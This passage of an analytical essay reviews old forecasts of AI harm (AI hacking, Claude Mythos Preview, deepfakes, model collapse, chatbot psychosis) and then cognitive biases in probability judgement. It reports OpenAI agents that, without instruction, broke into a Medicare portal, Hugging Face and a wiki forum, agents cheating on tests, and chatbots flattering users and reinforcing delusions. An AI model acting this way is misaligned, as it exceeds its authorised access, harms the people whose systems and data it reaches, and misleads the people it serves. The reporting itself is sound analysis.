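On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

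The best evidence comes from free, publicly available software, because outsiders checked part of the results. The model scanned more than 1,000 such projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it estimated were serious. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of them and found that 1,587, or 90.6 per cent, were real. The model had overrated almost a third of these real flaws, but the other 1,094 were as serious as it had estimated.

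It is less clear whether this was a sudden leap. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished between finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it. On tests that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was harder to establish. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but spending on the search had also jumped. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better than the AI tools that had already scanned the code.

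### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. No user had asked for an attack. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents the government released.

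OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after the break-in, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, whose staff first saw the message a day and a half later. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had deleted data, kept access to the system, or reached patient records, personal information or login details.

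The political response was much larger than the known damage. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

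OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face's systems during the July tests. In early September, Reuters revealed that agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then adopted a new disclosure framework and published six more reports (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September, it had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). That phrase could cover much less than a break-in, so the warnings can't be counted as successful attacks. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical",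 though it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

### What changed after 2023

Hutchins had noticed that ChatGPT failed when a job had several parts, and a simple calculation shows why this matters so much. One test used by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models, is a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. If every step has to work and each has the same independent chance of success, the chance of finishing is that number multiplied by itself 32 times:

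| Chance that each step works | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model can therefore improve a great deal, from succeeding at 80 per cent of steps to 90 per cent, and still be almost useless to an attacker, but a further gain of a few points then makes it dangerous. People who watched only for completed attacks would have seen almost nothing for years, then a sudden change.

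In April 2026 AISI noted that the best models of two years earlier "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase a year. Mythos Preview then beat the trend. An early version finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished it in six of ten. In the simple model above, that corresponds to a rise in the success rate per step from about 96 to 98 per cent.

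Tools also helped. In 2023 a chatbot could write code but not run it, so a person had to test it. In Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Gut Check*, Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security called this ChatGPT's main weakness as a weapon. An agent can run the code, see an error and try again. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, one independent second try raises the chance of success to 96 per cent per step, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps from less than one in a thousand to 27 per cent. Real errors often repeat, so the true gain would be smaller.

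The third change was cost. Anthropic charged its partners $25 for every million tokens that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so at those prices one attempt at the simulated attack would cost at most $2,500 to $12,500, depending on how many of the tokens were read and how many written. With six successes in ten attempts, that is roughly $4,000 to $21,000 per completed attack. A government could easily afford this, but a casual vandal could not. AISI says that such tasks would take human professionals days.

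### A different mechanism

Brundage and colleagues predicted the harm more accurately than the technology. They expected attackers to use specialised hacking tools based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and on neural networks that search for inputs likely to make software fail. The attackers in the 2025 campaign instead used a general-purpose language model that its developer sold mainly for ordinary programming. Developers do use reinforcement learning in training such models, but the attackers did not have to do that training themselves.

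This made the forecast harder to assess. The most important development was that models sold to office workers were getting better at writing and running code, and a reader who followed only specialised hacking programs would have missed it.

The 2018 report also covered only people who use AI to do harm, and explicitly left unintended harm to the separate field of AI safety. Nobody intended to rob Medicare, so defences that look for hostile users would not have found one. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents therefore fell outside the report's scope, while the espionage campaign was the kind of harm it predicted but came about two and a half years after its five-year forecast period ended.

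The prediction about tailored phishing is harder to judge. Criminals and state groups now use language models to write messages to their targets, as the scams described earlier show, but it is unclear how much more often these messages succeed.

### Less damage than the worst forecasts

No publicly known AI-run attack has come close to WannaLaugh. The espionage group failed against most of its targets, and nobody has shown that patients' records left Medicare. Epoch AI notes that sceptics also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview on many tests and launched without catastrophe.

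The tests also make attacks look easier than they usually are. AISI's simulated networks were small, and the model started with access to them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* explains that the networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. In April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concluded that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. However, many real organisations are poorly protected.

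Prevention may explain some of the calm. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to make such models available to everyone. This counts against Hutchins's expectation that filters would keep pace. The known damage is also a minimum, because spies try to stay hidden and OpenAI took weeks to notice what its own agent had done.

The same models also help defenders. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

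Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain free software, and they had fixed 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported, which left almost 1,300 without a known fix. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. The count came early in the usual 90-day repair period and may have missed some fixes that weren't announced. Still, an attacker who gets hold of a similar model could find and exploit the flaws that remain.

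### A fair verdict in 2023

Anyone judging the 2018 forecast when its five years ended should have called it a miss. Nobody had documented the attacks it described, and the 62 per cent at Black Hat who expected them within a year also appeared to have been wrong. A few attacks may have used AI without anyone noticing, since investigators can seldom tell whether a person or a program wrote an email, but they would have noticed if AI had transformed cybercrime.

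Five years without AI-run attacks did not justify concluding that they would never come. Suppose the judge had begun in 2018 with even odds that the idea was wrong, and had thought that, if it was right, the attacks were equally likely to start in any of the next 15 years. If the idea was right, five quiet years had a probability of two thirds, so they should have raised the chance that it was wrong only from 50 to 60 per cent. Kudelski Security's argument was sound for the tools of its day but was weak evidence about later ones.

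A government that dismissed the idea would mainly have lost time. AISI began tracking these abilities in 2023, when the results were unimpressive, so it could recognise the acceleration. The dismissive government would have had no such record when the espionage campaign became public, and less time to get software repaired before Mythos Preview. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from that delay, but the modest damage so far suggests that it would have been small up to now.

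Dark Reading warned that exaggerated fears about ChatGPT were themselves harming IT teams. But much of the sensible preparation took little effort and was useful even without AI attacks. Microsoft in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026 both recommended requiring more than a password to log in, which also stops human attackers.

### Telling "wrong" from "not yet"

Hutchins had given two kinds of reason for doubt. One was that the model could not do the work, which better models might change. The other was that novices already had easy access to malware, which better models would not change. A judge who separated these reasons could have written down in 2023 what to watch for:

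| Sign | If the forecast was wrong | If it was early | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task that models complete | Levels off | Keeps growing | Doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 |
| Cost of a complete attempt | Stays above the cost of skilled labour | Falls towards it or below | At most about $12,500 for a 32-step test in 2026 |
| What real attackers use AI for | Stays at drafting and translation | Spreads to whole stages of an attack | Drafting in early 2024, most of a campaign by September 2025, by Anthropic's estimate |
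| Flaws found in well-tested software | Few, or mostly false alarms | Many real ones | Over 1,000 confirmed as serious by May 2026 |

Some of these signs appeared before the harm did. By the time Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, the company's tests had shown AI hacking ability doubling in six months, and that summer it had reported attacks in which people still directed the AI closely. Hutchins's second reason has held up better, because the first documented campaign came from a state-sponsored group that could build its own attack system, not from a novice.

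The forecast of mass damage on the scale of WannaLaugh is still unresolved. Such damage would become more likely if models began to succeed against networks with active defenders or if ordinary criminals began to run campaigns like the one in 2025, and less likely if maintainers learned to fix flaws as quickly as models find them. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which will test whether models can succeed against them.

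## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

The predicted AI hacking happened two and a half years after the forecast period ended, while nobody has yet traced a national election result to a deepfake. The table compares all seven cases as of December 2026.

| Case | Harm predicted | Time implied | What happened | Best explanation | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | A flood of machine-written disinformation, spam and fraud | Soon after release in 2019 | Little known misuse of GPT-2, routine misuse of later models | Late arrival, partly displaced | Fairly firm for GPT-2, weak on public opinion |
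| Election deepfakes | Fakes that swing national votes | 2024 | No traceable effect on a major result | Wrong mechanism, partly displaced | Firm against a huge effect, weak against a small one |
| Driverless cars | Cars that must choose whom to kill, or that misread altered signs | None given | No known crash of either kind, but other failures | Wrong mechanism, partly displaced | Moderate, because such cars are still few |
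| Model collapse | AI text on the web ruins later models | "A few generations", in the press | No documented collapse of a deployed model | Wrong mechanism | Firm against gibberish, weak against lost variety |
| Over-literal machine | AI obeys the words of a request and causes disaster | None given | Chatbots usually grasp the intent, but agents cheat and overreach | Wrong mechanism, for the popular version | Firm for the popular version, open for the original |
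| Biological weapons | Chatbots guide untrained people through an attack | 2025 to 2026, for the ability | Far more capable models, no known attack | Too early to choose | Open |
| AI hacking | Attacks run largely by AI | Early 2023 | First documented campaign in September 2025 | Late arrival | Firm on arrival, open on mass damage |

No row in the table is best explained by unseen harm, but that means little, because a harm nobody noticed could hardly appear there. Some verdicts may also change. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that AI caused no catastrophe in the 2024 elections but warns against mistaking that for stability.

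### Errors that recur

Several forecasts were based on the assumption that people would do something once it had been shown to be possible. Altered road signs are the clearest example. The stickers can work, but anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can just remove it. Election deepfakes are another example, because a slowed-down video could mislead people almost as well as an AI fake. Hacking is an exception, because spies had good reason to use the technology and did so once the models were capable enough.

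The GPT-2 and deepfake forecasts also assumed that the step AI made cheaper was the main obstacle. A propagandist might spend 5 per cent of the budget on writing and the rest on getting the text seen. If writing became free, the same money would buy only about 5 per cent more propaganda. But a hacking group that spends 80 per cent of its budget on skilled labour could run five times as many campaigns if AI did that work for free. The percentages are invented, but such a difference would explain why AI has helped hackers more than propagandists. For biological weapons, it is still unclear whether the main obstacle is knowledge, which chatbots supply, or practical skill.

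Forecasters often imagined attackers as able and patient as themselves. Clark admitted this about GPT-2, and the researchers who designed the road stickers had full access to the program they were fooling. In the biological case, Esvelt, an expert, could judge ChatGPT's instructions, while many novices in the 2025 laboratory trial followed bad advice. This error affected the hacking forecast less, since a skilled, state-sponsored group ran the first documented campaign. Model collapse, the crash dilemma and the over-literal machine involve no attacker.

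Model collapse is the best example of a forecast that assumed people would not adapt. It assumed that developers would discard their human text and keep training on unchecked model output even as their models got worse. The popular genie story similarly assumed that programmers would keep writing goals by hand. Amodei avoided this error by making his warning about biological weapons conditional on a lack of safeguards. Defenders against hacking did respond, but they have repaired flaws much more slowly than AI finds them.

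Some forecasts put events too early and others too late. OpenAI in 2019 and the hacking forecasters in 2018 expected harm too early, while Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected machines to acquire a usable grasp of human values later than they did. Amodei's date for biological capability looks about right, if his own company's assessment is correct. The crash dilemma prediction did not include a date.

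### Does slow adoption limit the harm?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who analysed the 2024 election deepfakes, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, even if the methods improve quickly. Their reason, given in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, is that inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products each have their own speed limits.

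One study found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, testing slows adoption further. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in testing.

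Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to machines that take instructions too literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

Driverless cars fit this account of slow adoption well. They took over two decades to develop, and there are still few of them. AI hacking moved much faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on slow adoption in their argument about misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that they apply that reasoning to jobs. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. For misuse, they ask whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and they note that automated tools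 have found software flaws better than people for years, yet have mainly strengthened defence.

Slow adoption can make misuse worse, because most defenders work in organisations that change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and want governments to invest in defending them.

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates that view as the claim that risks are realised when AI "is deployed, not when it is developed". But OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent able to reach outside systems already counts as deployed. If so, the public can't rely on the slow sale and adoption of products for protection, because the harm can come before there is a product.

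A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The hacking case supports the point about timing, since attackers went from minor uses of AI to a largely AI-run campaign in about a year and a half.

### Panics about new technology

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, offers a different explanation for exaggerated fears. She names the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever, and divides it into four stages:

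1. **Panic creation.** A new technology spreads, and people link it to something that already worries them, usually about the young.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain attention by taking up the worry, but leave scientists to find the answers.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists have no shared theory from earlier technologies, so they start again with the same basic questions.
4. **No progress, new panic.** Their results come too late to guide policy, and a newer technology restarts the cycle.

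In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency and helped bring about legal restrictions on them. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed television and video games for it.

Simon and Altay regard the alarm about AI and elections as another example of this cycle. The cycle describes that case well, since politicians and the press promoted the fear before there was much evidence. It describes model collapse and hacking less well, because technical specialists were the first to give those warnings.

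Orben's cycle can explain why a fear attracts attention and why that attention moves on before researchers have settled the question. It can't show whether the fear is true, because a harmful technology could go through the same four stages. If nine in ten harmful technologies cause a panic, and so do nine in ten harmless ones, the panic is no evidence either way. A true fear can also fade. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* finds that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, so a fear may fade because people have got used to the technology.

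People can also panic about the wrong harm. *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* (Klenske, 2025) reports a talk by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who said that early critics of the car worried that it would frighten horses when they should have been discussing pollution, demand for fossil fuels and the growth of suburbs. Tufekci thinks people make such mistakes because they compare a new technology with the thing it replaces and forget what changes when millions use it.

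### The year-2000 bug and the difficulty of proving prevention

Prevention may have contributed to several of the seven cases, but it is not the best explanation for any of them. The Y2K bug shows how hard it is to determine whether prevention averted a failure, even when the preventive effort was enormous.

Nobody knows exactly what the Y2K repairs cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites estimates of about $100 billion to $225 billion for the United States, and of $320 billion and $500 billion worldwide.

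The sceptics' best evidence is the quiet New Year in countries that had apparently done little, but it is weaker than it looks. Critics cited a figure of £1.6 million for Italy, but according to Goodwin, in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, this covered only the running of the country's coordination office and left out billions spent by government departments and businesses. The Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated how many repairs other countries made in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations had simply set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

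Failures were also under-reported. On an official international website, 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Some failures elsewhere were serious. American intelligence satellites, for example, were out of action for hours.

Others judged the Y2K repairs more favourably than Quiggin did. According to the journalist Barton, the research company IDC attributed 70 billion dollars to hype, about a fifth of its estimate of the worldwide cost. The Senate committee, which had pressed for repairs for nearly two years, judged the effort justified. Quiggin complained that no government had seriously compared the costs with the benefits afterwards. Australia published a 17-page official report on its programme, which was estimated to cost 12 billion Australian dollars.

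Tests on embedded chips, the small computers inside equipment such as lifts, were more informative than the quiet New Year. People had repaired so much by then that the lack of trouble couldn't show what would have happened without repairs, but a test on an unrepaired chip could. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of these chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing suggested a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower.

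Researchers can test some claims about AI safeguards in the same way, by removing the safeguard under controlled conditions. In the 2025 laboratory trial, chatbots gave novices no clear advantage even with the safety filters off. Filters therefore probably don't explain the lack of amateur biological attacks until then, though they could matter much more with 2026 models.

Safeguards explain little in the cases of GPT-2, election deepfakes and model collapse. The limits on access to Claude Mythos Preview plausibly mattered more for hacking. Developers trained chatbots to follow people's intentions, but they would have needed to do that to sell them even without the warnings about genies. Careful mapping and gradual expansion probably prevented ordinary crashes with driverless cars, but the lack of sticker attacks has more to do with motive.

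### What the selection leaves out

These seven forecasts were selected because they once looked wrong, and selecting this way can make warnings about AI seem much less reliable than they are. Suppose forecasters published 100 warnings about AI, of which 60 came true on time, 20 came true late and 20 never came true. Someone who collected only the warnings that had ever looked wrong would find 40, and might conclude that no warning ever comes true on time.

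Many harms did arrive roughly as people had predicted. Criminals use cloned voices and faces for fraud, and people make sexual deepfakes of others without consent. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. They also describe a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's agents similarly cheated on their tests in 2026, with much worse consequences.

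Other harms, such as chatbots drawing people into delusion or self-harm, were not in any of the seven forecasts and surprised almost everyone. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes one exception. In 2023, Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality.

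By 2026 there were many reports of such cases. ChatGPT users described their own delusions in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of delusional users' conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs, including dangerous ones. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the danger comes from a combination of a vulnerable person, intensive use, and a chatbot that flatters its users and sometimes invents facts.

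A case in Aquilina (2026), *Digital Echo Chambers*, shows why the cause is hard to establish. A 13-year-old girl arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. Her parents found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months. It had told her someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had gone a week without sleep, so physical illness may have contributed to her symptoms.

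Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the health records of a large American medical centre for cases of AI psychosis. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that such cases appear to be rare and that 61 per cent involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. These patients may be especially vulnerable, but they also tend to be young and may just use chatbots more.

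According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused delusions. The chatbot may have triggered them, made them worse, or become part of delusions that were developing anyway. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year, whether or not they use AI. Among a billion users, that would be 250,000 people, many of whom would have strange chatbot conversations on their phones. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, there would be another 25,000 cases a year. That would be a serious harm, but no one could tell those cases from the rest by reading individual case reports.

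The evidence on suicide has a similar weakness. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a paper that links extensive chatbot use to severe harm, including suicide, but people already in distress may use chatbots more. *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (American Psychological Association, 2026) reports that psychologists are nevertheless pressing for protections for vulnerable users. Such protections seem reasonable while the cause is uncertain, especially for children.

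These harms also show a gap in the argument from slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Yet Aquilina cites a national survey of almost 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 25 per cent had used chatbots for mental health support. No hospital or regulator had to approve this use before it spread.

### What a fair count would need

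A fair count would begin with every warning about AI in a fixed set of publications and years, including those nobody remembers. Researchers would record each warning's wording, date and conditions before looking up what happened, and would count each idea once, however many articles repeated it. Judges who did not know the source of each warning would then decide whether it came true. They would need separate categories for warnings too vague to judge and for those whose deadlines had not passed.

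That would show how often warnings come true, but not how many harms catch people by surprise. To count the surprises, researchers would have to start from harms that occurred and search for earlier warnings. A list of those harms depends on companies reporting their failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that even Europe's reporting duty has important limits, and cites the breach of the Australian health portal as an example of the risk that incidents go unreported.

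The researchers would also have to decide how prominent a warning must be. If Østergaard's 2023 suggestion is enough, someone foresaw the danger of chatbot delusions. If the warning must have reached the chatbots' developers in time for them to act, the researchers would need to find out who had read it. In both counts, they should also report the size of each harm, so that an epidemic doesn't count the same as a batch of spam.

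## How to put a probability on an imagined failure

A record of old warnings shows how often forecasters have been right, but people have to judge the probability of a new warning before they know the outcome. Most start by picturing the failure. Psychologists have studied the effects of this since the 1970s and found that people tend to overestimate the probability of a failure they have pictured in detail and underestimate the probability of those they have not thought of.

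### Events that are easy to picture

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reported an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did, although they had learned nothing new about either man. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily.

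News coverage can have a similar effect. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, described studies in which people estimated how many Americans die from each of 41 causes. They thought murder killed about as many people as strokes, but strokes killed about 11 times as many. Two newspapers on opposite coasts printed about three times as many articles about murders as about deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that newspapers may also follow their readers' interests, so the coverage may not have caused the error.

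They also thought that discussing an unlikely hazard could make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Their example was early research on moving genes between organisms. Its leading scientists raised some hypothetical dangers and soon regretted it, because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-2.

Adding detail can even lead people to give contradictory estimates. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students about disasters that might happen that year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2 per cent. The rest estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because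 an earthquake in California is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

Experienced people made this error too. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, were split into two groups. One group gave a 0.14 per cent chance to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other gave a 0.47 per cent chance to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about these results, Yudkowsky asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. Predictions that spell out the route to a failure are especially prone to this error, because each added step makes the story more convincing but less likely.

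The wording of the question makes a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 per cent gave the second, smaller group the higher percentage. When they asked how many out of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent of students made the mistake. That fell to 11 per cent among students who estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the combination.

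### Reasons missing from the list

People make the opposite error with causes that nobody has named. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed college students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named categories, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions with three of the six categories missing. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. Each person then estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each category.

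Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The students moved only a small part of them, and professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience moved less than half:

| Group | "Other" with the full list | "Other" with a shortened list | Share needed to match the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first shortened list | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
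| Students, second shortened list | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, first shortened list | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. The groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics. The researchers compared people's answers with each other and not with repair records, so the results show that the answers were inconsistent but not which were closer to the truth.

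Slovic and colleagues thought the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully for what was missing. Expertise seems to help, but even experts probably assign too little probability to "everything else."

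### How one mind makes both errors

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation that covers both errors. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of one description against another is its share of their combined support:

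judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

The important assumption is that unpacking, Tversky and Koehler's term for splitting a vague description into specific parts, usually increases the description's support. The parts may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make those they remembered more prominent.

Suppose a forecaster thinks about how a chatbot might cause serious harm. "Fraud" has a support of 30 and "everything else" has 20, so the forecaster gives fraud a probability of 60 per cent. A colleague then splits "everything else" into bad medical advice, leaked secrets and emotional dependence, with supports of 15, 10 and 10. These add up to 35, so the probability of fraud falls to 46 per cent, although the forecaster has learned nothing about how often any of these harms occur.

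Experiments on doctors support the theory. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 doctors at Stanford University to estimate the probabilities of possible diagnoses for a young woman with pain in her lower abdomen. Some judged two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and they gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. Others judged a longer list, which named three of the diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered in the short one. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. The probability given to gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31 to 16 per cent with the longer list.

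In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack: he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the average probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. They added up to 164 per cent because the doctors gave too much weight to the one outcome they were asked about.

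A forecaster who studies a single vivid route to disaster makes the same mistake as the doctors in Tel Aviv, and one who lists five routes and then adds "other" makes the same mistake as the mechanics. Both assign too much probability to the routes they describe and too little to those they leave vague.

Unpacking a possibility into more specific cases doesn't guarantee a better estimate, because a longer list can keep raising the total probability people assign to it. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, and suggest that unpacking the alternatives to a favoured answer may reduce overconfidence. For an imagined AI failure, those alternatives include the ways nothing goes wrong, so someone who lists routes to disaster should also list reasons attackers might not bother.

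### Multiplying steps and combining routes

People are also poor at guessing the probability that several things will all happen. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people sets of three spinners, like those in board games, and asked how likely all three arrows were to stop on black. If each spinner is half black, the answer is 12.5 per cent. Overall, people greatly overestimated such probabilities. The combination can't be more likely than its least likely spinner, but fewer than half of them consistently kept their estimates within that limit. It is safer to estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results.

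Suppose a route to some AI failure has four steps, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The probability of the whole route is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent. A reader who remembers only that the first step is very likely would probably guess much higher.

Suppose there are ten such routes and they are independent, so that what happens on one does not affect the others. The chance that a given route does not occur is 0.973, so the chance that none of the ten occurs is 0.973 to the tenth power, or about 0.76. The chance that at least one occurs is therefore about 24 per cent. Someone can consistently think that each scenario is far-fetched and that one of them may well happen.

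But routes are seldom independent. The same company's safeguards might stand in the way of all ten, for instance, and either hold against all of them or fail against all of them. In the table, each route still has a probability of 2.7 per cent, but some steps are now common to all ten:

| Steps that all ten routes share | At least one route occurs | Three or more occur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.2% |
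| The 0.3 step | 18% | 1.6% |
| The 0.5 and 0.3 steps | 13% | 3.9% |
| All four | 2.7% | 2.7% |

When several possible failures share a step, none of them can happen if that step doesn't. This makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but much more likely that several things go wrong together. A forecaster who ignores shared steps may overstate the chance of at least one failure and understate the chance of several.

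When harm requires several safeguards to fail, shared causes have the opposite effect and make it more likely. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. If five systems each had a one in ten chance of failing independently, all five would fail one time in 100,000. Adding a one in 1,000 chance of a fire that disabled them all would make losing all five about 100 times more likely.

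### The multiple-stage fallacy

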